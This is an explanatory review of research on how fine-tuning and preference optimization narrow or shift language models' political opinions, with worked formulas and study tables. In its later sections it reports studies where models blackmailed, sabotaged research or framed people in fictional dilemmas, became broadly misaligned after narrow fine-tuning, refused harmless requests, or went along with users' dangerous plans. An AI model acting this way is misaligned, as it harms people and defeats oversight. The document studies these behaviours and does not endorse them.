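The assistants' replies were also far more alike than the pretrained models'. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared pairs of replies to the same question by calculating what share of all their two-word sequences occurred in both. For Qwen3, this share was 1.7% in the pretrained version and 23.8% in the assistant, or 14 times as high. For the two Olmo models, it was about 10 and 8 times as high in the assistants as in the pretrained versions. The assistants' replies were more alike even though the researchers had set their temperature to 1.5, which should make replies more varied.

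Similar wording is an imperfect sign of similar opinions. Two people can both oppose a tax in different words, and pretrained models often stray from the question, which makes their text look more diverse. The errors in the table are better evidence about opinions than wording is, because the judge discarded the wording.

For each of the 15 pairs of groups, the researchers measured how far apart the two groups' answers were in the survey and in the model. The pretrained models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them. If two groups differ by 0.20 in total variation, a typical pretrained model would show a difference of about 0.14 and a typical assistant about 0.40.

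The assistants' answers still roughly reflected which groups were far apart. The rank correlation between the group differences in the model's answers and the real ones was 0.59 for the 32B Olmo assistant, practically the same as the 0.61 for its pretrained version. The other two assistants did worse than their pretrained versions, and the 7B assistant's correlation of 0.35 could easily be due to chance.

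Grief-Albert and colleagues see the exaggeration as a sign of stereotyping, but narrowing alone could also produce it. Suppose one group splits 60/40 in favour of a policy and another splits 40/60. Squaring each group's probabilities and rescaling them turns the splits into about 69/31 and 31/69. The difference between the groups nearly doubles, from 20 to 38 percentage points, although each group's answers have only shifted further towards its own majority view.

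The prompts may also have contributed. An instruction to give the response "that a person with the following attribute would give" invites the typical answer, whereas an interview transcript doesn't. The experiment changed the prompt and the model together, so it can't separate their effects. It also covers only economic questions and fairly small models. Only the leading laboratories can repeat it on the largest models, because they don't release the pretrained versions.

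### How preference optimization can sharpen answers

There is a mathematical reason to expect some narrowing. In the standard form of RLHF, training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

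$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

The rewards come from people's comparisons. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B is $p = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The difference in reward is then $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the odds of the two answers after training are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

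Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work through a case in which 80% of raters prefer one answer and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the odds in favor of the majority's answer become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, so the fine-tuned model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

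The table applies the formula to other splits, again with a reference model that starts at 50/50.

| Raters who prefer A | Probability of A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, a model gives the same answer almost every time even if its raters were split nearly in half. DPO has the same optimum in theory, so training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

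Raising $\beta$ is only a partial solution. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result also depends on the reference model, even if the rewards capture people's preferences perfectly. With $\beta = 1$, if the reference model splits 80/20 and raters split 60/40 the same way, the odds are $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, so the tuned model gives the favoured answer 86% of the time. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no reward can make the tuned model give it.

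Several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for opinion questions:

- **Training reaches the optimum.** In practice, developers stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that this reduces the distortion but can't remove it, since the model is still heading for the same distorted target.
- **The raters compared these opinions.** Preference data mostly covers ordinary requests for help, and few raters will have had to choose between a bare "support" and a bare "oppose" on abortion. The reward for each is then a by-product of what raters liked elsewhere. If they liked balanced replies, sharpening would concentrate the answers on the midpoint of the scale.
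- **The data shows the real split.** Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair of replies. Unless the model can pool similar cases, a single judgement looks like a 100/0 preference, for which the formula has no finite reward difference. That makes the sharpening worse.
- **Disagreement reflects real differences in taste.** The raters of the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably error. If so, favouring the majority is useful because it works like taking a vote.

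The formula therefore gives a reason to expect narrowing, but it doesn't reliably predict how much. Better evidence comes from changing the training objective while keeping the data fixed. Slocum and colleagues gave the spread of the model's answers a separate weight, so they could increase the spread without weakening the pull toward the reference model. Models trained with a higher weight were less overconfident on factual multiple-choice questions and about as accurate. They also wrote more varied text, whereas the ordinary DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia when asked for stories about a doctor.

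But preference optimization can't fully explain the narrowing. Alpaca and Tulu, the two LLaMA assistants in the first table, had only supervised fine-tuning, and Tulu's entropy was still less than half the pretrained model's. Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers if the example replies all come from a similar point of view. It also appears to set most of a model's stances, as the next section discusses.

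### One persona or less entropy

Marks and colleagues explain the narrowing differently. They compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. On this view, post-training narrows the answers by selecting one of these characters, the Assistant, and refining it.

For example, suppose half of a model's characters support a policy with 95% probability, and the other half oppose it with 95% probability. Averaged over the characters, the answers split 50/50 and have an entropy of 1 bit. Each character's own answers have an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and the other 0.71 bits come from not knowing which character will answer. Selecting one character removes the 0.71 bits without making any character more certain.

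An assistant playing a Democrat is a more complicated case because one character is imitating another. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that this filters every group's answers through the Assistant's idea of that group.

Their results fit both this account and the simpler one, a general loss of entropy, but some tests could separate the two. One is to look at questions on which the pretrained model is almost evenly split. Plain sharpening, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales, preserves an exact tie, whereas selecting a persona would often turn it into a firm answer.

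Groups that share a majority view provide another test. If 80% of one group and 70% of another support a policy, strong sharpening brings both close to 100% and the difference between them nearly disappears. A model that relies on stereotypes could exaggerate the difference even here. Grief-Albert and colleagues' data could show which happens if someone separated the questions on which two groups share a majority from the rest.

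A third test is to look at text that the Assistant isn't supposed to have written. If post-training lowers entropy everywhere, the model should also become more certain about the next word of a news story or an encyclopedia article. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions trained with RLHF. When the RLHF models continued their own text, they gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the pretrained models. On text written by people, however, the RLHF models gave slightly more tokens a non-negligible probability than the pretrained models.

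This counts against a uniform loss of entropy, although the number of possible tokens is only a rough measure of spread. It doesn't fully support the persona account either. The RLHF models predicted human-written text less well than the pretrained models, and further training on that kind of text didn't close the gap. If post-training had merely selected one character and left the others intact, we might expect the old ability to come back easily. Most likely, post-training both selects a character and changes the model in ways that are hard to undo.

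### Why further tuning can widen an assistant's answers

The narrowing helps explain why Terry's results went the other way. Terry started from an assistant that already put nearly all its probability on one digit for most questions. Further training could lower the measured entropy of those answers by at most a fraction of a bit, but could raise it by about 2 bits. Nearly any substantial change therefore had to spread the probability across more digits or move it to a different one.

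This is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. We can't use it to predict which of the two will happen, and an assistant can move from one confident answer to another, as Liu and colleagues' models did after training on one party's answers. But it does mean that widening in an already narrow model needs less explanation than it first seems to.

The closest evidence is in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to predict the answer distributions of 22 groups of Americans on 3,229 Pew questions that aren't in OpinionQA. They then tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Most of their experiments used pretrained models, but they also trained the assistant version of Llama 2 7B. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the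 models' answers and people's answers, on a different scale from Grief-Albert and colleagues'.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B, assistant | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

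Before this training, the assistant put most of its probability on one option, and its answers were much further from the public's than if it had given every option equal probability. Afterwards, it spread its probability more widely and did almost as well as the pretrained model on OpinionQA. It still did somewhat worse than the pretrained model on the General Social Survey, which again suggests that post-training isn't completely reversible.

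Suh and colleagues give the letter A as an example of the assistant's dominant option. Some of the narrowness in the assistant's answers may therefore have come from a tendency to favor a letter rather than an opinion, and the training may have partly removed that tendency.

The training targets also mattered. When Suh and colleagues trained the pretrained model only on each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, hardly better than before training. Their assistant learned to spread its answers over poll options because its training targets were spread that way. Terry's data contained no poll questions, so the survey experiment shows that an assistant's narrow answers can widen again, but it doesn't explain why training on sports teams would have that effect.

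Running Terry's experiment on the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-32B would be a direct test. The most useful questions would be those on which the pretrained model's answers are moderately spread out, so that they could either widen or narrow. If training on the sports data widened these answers too, the assistant's answers having little room to narrow couldn't be the main explanation. If they narrowed or stayed about the same, the starting point would matter a great deal, and the assistant's widening would be better evidence about the earlier post-training than about sports teams.

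## Which stage of post-training sets a model's stances

Comparing a pretrained model with the finished assistant shows that post-training changed its answers, but not whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference optimization changed them. Bhatia and colleagues separated the two by saving copies of their models throughout training and asking every copy the same questions. SFT moved the models' stances early on, often by a lot, while preference optimization on widely used datasets generally moved them less. But when the researchers built preference data around opposed stances, one preference optimization method moved a model's answers on abortion almost entirely to one side.

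### Following stances through training

Bhatia and colleagues started from four pretrained models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The test questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts about values from people in 75 countries. They chose 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty.

Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) wrote five replies to each question. GPT-4o gave the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

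Averaging over the replies and questions on a topic gives three shares that add up to 1. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one share over a stage of training:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is the average share of stance $s$. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

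Suppose a model's neutral share starts at 30%, reaches 66% a tenth of the way through training, peaks at 68% near the end, and finishes at 67%. The confidence interval for the peak is 64 to 72%. The drift magnitude is +0.37, the change from start to finish. The drift time is 0.10, because the share is already within the peak's interval at that point. If a share hardly moves, a short drift time means little, because the first checkpoint may already be within the interval.

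Both measures use averages over 50 questions, so they can miss changes in individual answers. For example, a model might support immigration with 60% probability on half the questions and 40% on the other half. If training changes these probabilities to 100% and 0%, the average stays at 50% and the drift magnitude is zero, even though every answer has become certain. The measures can detect a shift in a model's overall stance, but a result of "no drift" doesn't mean that its answers to each question are still as varied as before.

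### The stances in ordinary instruction data

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on one of two datasets, with three passes over the data. WildChat contains real people's conversations with an OpenAI chatbot. Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Developers use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach a view on immigration.

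WildChat and Alpaca still changed the models' answers about immigration. WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or roughly 69,000 conversations. The researchers saved this model only every 500 steps, out of about 6,000, so the shift may have come sooner. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. WildChat also made models more neutral across the other topics, while Alpaca made them more supportive.

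The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples similar in meaning to the test questions and classified their stances with the same method. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive.

In a sample of 500 WildChat examples counted as neutral, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Refusals therefore made up about 45% of all the WildChat examples on these topics, and a model trained on these examples may have learned to avoid the question rather than weigh both sides.

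A model can also get the "support" label merely by being agreeable, because several topics have names that few people would object to, such as "work-life balance and fair labor rights". The main SFT results are about whether a model takes a side at all. They don't show ordinary instruction data moving a model from supporting something to opposing it.

When SFT gives a model a stance, it may be copying one that an earlier model acquired through preference optimization. The answers in the Alpaca dataset, for example, come from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned on human feedback.

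### Preference data that rarely distinguishes stances

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training the SFT models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. They used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with 60,908 pairs of replies from each. They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent.

On UltraFeedback, DPO moved no share by more than 0.13 on the three tabulated topics (abortion, immigration and climate change), but SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, nearly twice the shift that Alpaca caused on immigration.

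The share of neutral replies also fell in all nine combinations of method and topic, by between 0.05 and 0.24. One possible reason is that some neutral replies were refusals. UltraFeedback's ratings include helpfulness, and refusals probably score low on it, so training could make a model take sides more often even if no rating was about politics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and this might help test explanations like this one.

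Bhatia and colleagues argue that the shifts are generally small because the preferred and rejected replies seldom differ in stance. In most pairs they compared, the two replies had very similar stance probabilities and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

This fits the theory that preference optimization sharpens answers, since the theory predicts sharpening only where one kind of reply is preferred over another. If supportive replies win half their comparisons with opposing ones, the sharpening formula multiplies the odds of a supportive reply by 1 for any value of $\beta$, so the odds stay the same as after SFT. The same training can still strongly favour a friendly tone, because friendly replies win more often. Preference optimization may also have made answers to individual questions more certain without changing the averages.

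### Preference data with opposed stances

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset in which the replies did differ in stance. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets, all related to the 11 topics, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposing reply to each. They then made two versions of the data with the same text. The supportive reply was always the preferred one in the first version, and the opposing reply was in the second.

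The table shows the results for the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The "support" columns give the change in the support share after training the model to prefer supportive replies, and the "oppose" columns give the change in the oppose share after training it to prefer opposing ones.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
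| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ rights | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.61 | +0.33 | −0.01 |

DPO had by far the largest effect. Bhatia and colleagues write that it amplifies a stance the SFT model already favoured, but moves a model only partway towards one it rarely expressed. In their immigration example, they give 0.46 as the change in support after training towards opposition, but in their full results, opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

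The general claim doesn't hold for this model either. On abortion, its oppose share rose by 90 percentage points, so it ended at 90% or higher. The shift towards opposition was larger than the shift towards support on 6 of the 11 topics. The claim fits Qwen3-4B better, since its shift towards support was larger on 9 topics. These comparisons are rough, because a model that already supports something most of the time has little room to support it more.

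SimPO moved the Llama model towards support on several topics but rarely towards opposition. When the opposing replies were preferred, the support share fell on nearly every topic, but the model mostly became more neutral. On gender and LGBTQ+ rights, for example, support fell by 0.15 and neutrality rose by 0.16. The model could move away from the rejected replies without adopting the preferred ones because SimPO's loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the two, and making the rejected reply less likely also widens that gap.

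The labels seem unreliable on racism. DPO training towards opposition raised the oppose share by 0.15, but it raised the support share even more, by 0.18. Perhaps GPT-4o counted some replies in favour of anti-racist measures as "support" for the topic.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods to their objectives. Weakening PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT version allowed larger shifts, and SimPO's training signal fades once the preferred reply is ahead by a target margin. But they also ran DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the rate they used for PPO and SimPO. They took these settings from earlier work on each method, so the comparison shows what each does under typical settings, but not how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its objective rather than its larger steps.

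PPO's small effect may also depend on the starting model. In the results for the Alpaca-trained Llama model, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. It moved the model further towards opposition than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. However, the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen3-4B, so at least one set must be wrong.

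If the figures are right for either model, a plausible reason for the difference is that PPO learns from replies the model itself writes. A model that mostly stays neutral produces few opposing replies for PPO to reinforce. DPO doesn't have this limitation because its replies come from the dataset.

The experiment shows that preference optimization can change a model's stances. It is less clear why ordinary preference data changes them so little, because the synthetic data differs from it in two ways. The two replies in each synthetic pair take opposing stances, and every pair is about one of the 11 topics. In ordinary data, pairs on these topics are mixed in with requests for recipes, code and homework help. Training on a few thousand opposed pairs scattered through UltraFeedback would show whether opposing replies are enough to change a model's stances when most of the data is about other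 things.

### Evidence from Gemini and Claude

Bhatia and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters and used SFT datasets far simpler than a large developer's. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar pattern in production models. The team applied only the SFT part of Gemini's post-training to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

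The SFT-only and released Gemini models scored about the same on tests of whether they made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or cheated on a coding task. This surprised the researchers, who limit the claim to Gemini. The tests cover safety rather than political opinions, and they can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining because there are no scores for the pretrained models. One reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. If so, the result would provide little evidence about other companies' models.

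Even when SFT is responsible for a trait, deleting the examples that show it often works poorly as a way to remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same team, investigates why. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Both traits mostly disappeared when the team used the answers from Olmo's own training data, which other companies' models had written.

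The researchers then traced the confusion about dates to the 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and blackmail to the 5% where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to just those prompts with answers from the Olmo data removed each trait. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because Gemini's remaining answers were enough to teach the trait.

If political stances behave the same way, which they may not, a developer couldn't make a model neutral just by deleting political conversations from its SFT data. The remaining answers might still reflect the leanings of the model that wrote them, much as training on economics alone changed political answers in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. Replacing the political answers with ones that take a different stance would be more likely to work.

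In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which training data changes a model's behaviour in situations that the data doesn't cover. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

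A much smaller dataset lowered the rate even more, to about 1%. It had 3 million tokens, compared with about 30 million for the similar dilemmas. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on the similar dilemmas.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote the advice in each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

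These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. That training also improved models that hadn't had the special preparation, so for Claude, reinforcement learning did more than preserve what the earlier stages had set. This is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' results, because here the rewards did distinguish the behaviour the researchers wanted to change.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The same gap appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models. A model can therefore learn to describe a character's values without always stating them as its own.

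Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data, which Kutasov and colleagues found after trying many datasets, seems to be an exception. They think the original misbehaviour occurred because Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which took place in ordinary chats, didn't carry over well to tasks where the model could use tools. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances only in replies to single questions, so the stances they traced to SFT might not hold when a model is, for example, choosing sources for a report on immigration.

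## Fine-tuning on economics and music: shifts in a consistent political direction

Terry's two lists of sports teams moved a model's political answers in much the same way, and towards neither party. Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat found shifts with a much clearer direction in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics, and its answers about criminal justice, health and the environment moved in the same direction. Fine-tuning on answers about music had a similar effect.

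The shifts are fairly well supported, but there is less direct evidence for the proposed cause, which is that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers as that person on other subjects.

### Datasets with a consistent point of view

For the economics data, Graham and colleagues took 200 questions and generated a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer is that it is better to tax consumption than capital, while the left-leaning answer is that capital income and wealth should be taxed progressively. The answers are written in dry academic prose and stay within economics. A second version of the data has the same content in the tone of a typical ChatGPT reply.

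The other datasets were smaller:

- **Music and politics:** 100 questions about songs and artists, with answers from a conservative working-class American or from a progressive listener.
- **Music and taste:** 150 questions with answers from a classical-music snob or from someone who enjoys everything.
- **Food safety:** 100 questions with accurate answers, accurate answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, or false answers.
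- **Commercial uses:** 62 business and finance questions, 50 on workplace policy and 50 on selling supplements.

The word "innocuous" doesn't fit some of this data well. The music answers were written to portray a political type, and the workplace answers include opinions on pronouns and on why women leave a company. The economics and finance data are better examples of text that a company might use without expecting to change the model's answers on other political topics.

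### Breadth and amplification

GPT-4.1 also served as the judge. It scored the political lean of each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a test question $p$ is

$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar{s}_k(p, m_{\mathrm{ft}}) - \bar{s}_k(p, m_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score over repeated replies on dimension $k$ (such as social values), $m_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned variant and $m_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the starting model, here an assistant. A negative shift is a move to the right.

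*Generalisation breadth* is the range of untrained categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. The main test had ten categories of social, moral and cultural questions. Another eight categories covered everyday preferences such as food and holidays. As a negative control, the test also included 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills.

*Generalisation amplification* is the part of the shift that goes beyond what few-shot prompting produces. Few-shot prompting puts examples in the starting model's prompt without changing its weights. Graham and colleagues gave the starting model five random training examples and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. They then subtracted the resulting shift from the fine-tuned model's.

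Within economics, five right-leaning examples shifted GPT-4.1's score nearly as much as fine-tuning did. On economics questions that weren't in the training data, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54, the right-leaning variant scored 0.31, and GPT-4.1 with the five examples scored 0.32. The shifts are −0.23 and −0.22, so the amplification is only −0.01.

### Shifts on untrained topics

Across the ten main categories, the mean shift was −0.19 after right-leaning economics training and +0.17 after left-leaning training. A later scoring of the same models, with five replies per question, gave −0.20 and +0.19, and the shift was significant in every category for both kinds of training. The table shows averages across the ten categories from the later scoring.

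| Training data | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic prose | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| Economics, assistant's tone | −0.13 | +0.16 |
| Business and finance | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Music and politics | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Music and taste (classical, popular) | −0.03 | +0.16 |

In the original scoring, the finance data produced 73% of the main economics effect on the right and 78% on the left. The workplace data moved the model left by 0.15, which is 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics data.

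A wider spread of answers alone couldn't produce this pattern if GPT-4.1 starts near the middle of the scale on these topics, as it does on economics. General damage to the model's abilities is also an unlikely cause. GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and every variant scored within a percentage point of that except the one trained on false food-safety answers, which scored 78.4%.

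Scores on the negative control, which asked about hobbies, barely changed in the economics runs but did change in the food-safety runs. The judge in those runs scored replies on a scale from rigorously scientific to credulous, and even training on accurate answers in a wellness voice raised the control score by 0.27. Most questions about hobbies don't call for a scientific position, so the judge was probably responding to tone. Tone alone is a less likely explanation for the results of another test. When users described dangerous health plans or delusions, the wellness-voice variant challenged them less than GPT-4.1 did, and the false-answer variant hardly challenged them at all.

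Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved the model right by about 0.05. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that the "balanced" data still had right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1. But the balanced variant scored 0.50 on economics, the middle of the scale, so training may instead have pulled a slightly left-leaning model to the centre. This explanation depends on whether the judge's 0.50 is neutral. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judge models scored a deliberately balanced reply as moderately left-leaning.

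### Extreme answers

Some variants also gave extreme answers, including racial pseudoscience and support for political violence, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. The most informative test used eight open questions that only asked what the model thought of a social group or issue. The right-leaning economics variant gave an extreme answer 28% of the time, the right-leaning music variant 51%, and the false food-safety variant 69%. GPT-4.1 and the balanced variants never did. These rates are imprecise because the test had only eight questions; the 95% interval for the right-leaning economics variant runs from 7% to 48%.

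Results from prompts that pushed for an extreme answer are harder to interpret. On the right-wing prompts, the balanced economics variant was as extreme as the right-leaning one (both scored 0.28 out of 1, against 0.09 for GPT-4.1). On the left-wing prompts, the right-leaning variant scored 0.31, not far below the left-leaning variant's 0.37. These scores probably reflect how readily a model goes along with the user as much as its politics. Fraser and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning data can make models more compliant, which could explain a good part of these results.

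### Inferring who wrote the answers

On Graham and colleagues' account, the model picks up an identity that the training answers have in common. One way to write this down is to treat the model as a mixture of possible writers:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $k$ is a kind of writer. Suppose a model gives a 10% weight to conservative economists, and each training answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from one of them as from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, ten such answers multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the weight rises to 87%. The model would then also answer questions about prisons as a conservative economist would.

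Giving more weight to a writer the model can already imitate lowers the loss on all 200 answers at once. Gradient descent may well find that solution before it finds a separate one for each answer or a rule that covers only economics, even though fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule.

The account requires models to associate nonpolitical subjects with politics, and they do. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could reliably identify people's politics from general conversation. Earlier work had shown that openly political training data has broad effects. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues shifted models' answers on several topics by training them on partisan answers about one, sometimes with only 100 examples.

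Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that models infer something about the writer. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as advising violence, to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The same code didn't have a similar effect when the user in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

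Nobody has run that control on the economics data. It would be easy to run by adding "Make the free-market case" to every question and leaving the answers unchanged. If the model is inferring a writer's convictions, this change should remove most of the shifts on other topics, because anyone might write such an answer on request.

The bird-names experiment that Terry cites comes from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data changed a model broadly. The nineteenth-century bird names suggested a historical period rather than a motive.

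Researchers have also looked for personas inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable components. One component, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results in four open models and traced the components to web text about villains and domination. Both papers study misalignment, and Graham and colleagues list the equivalent test for political shifts as future work.

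### Personas or a left-right scale

A model could also shift on many topics without adopting a persona, if those topics share a representation of left and right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of four models on left-leaning answers and others on right-leaning answers, then compared them. About 4% of the neurons they examined differed between the copies regardless of the training topic. Transferring the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning copy to the original model moved its answers right on every topic. Freezing them during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average, so most of the spread must happen some other way.

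One odd result from Graham and colleagues fits a shared left-right scale better than a persona. They asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. GPT-4.1 chose "right" over "left" 45% of the time, the right-leaning economics variant 49% and the left-leaning one 36%. Conservatives aren't known for turning right at forks, so it's more likely that the political and physical senses of "right" are linked inside the model.

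A persona explains other results better. The false food-safety variant accepted claims from both left and right that opposed mainstream opinion, as a person who distrusts experts might. The right-leaning economics variant engaged with academic-sounding claims about race but resisted conspiracy theories. The classical-music variant moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) and left on the environment (+0.08), which Graham and colleagues attribute to a snobbish professor not being a typical right-winger.

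That explanation is reasonable, but it came after the results. With enough freedom in describing the persona, someone could find one that fits almost any mixture of answers. A stricter test would have people read the training answers and predict the writer's views in each category before anyone trains the model.

Few-shot prompting comes close to such a prediction, because the model extends the writer's perspective to new topics. It worked for left-leaning economics, where five examples moved answers in the ten categories by an average of +0.15, compared with +0.21 for fine-tuning. For right-leaning economics, the examples moved answers by only −0.01, compared with −0.21 for fine-tuning, and they moved answers on criminal justice slightly left. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a preview of fine-tuning because it takes less compute, but this fails for right-leaning economics, where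 a preview would be most useful.

If GPT-4.1 could easily infer from five answers that their writer was conservative, the prompt should have worked better. Five answers may be too few, which is easy to check because all 200 come to roughly 30,000 words and would fit in GPT-4.1's prompt. Or GPT-4.1's earlier training may have made right-leaning answers less likely, an effect that further training can overcome but a prompt can't. It's also possible that fine-tuning doesn't work by this kind of inference.

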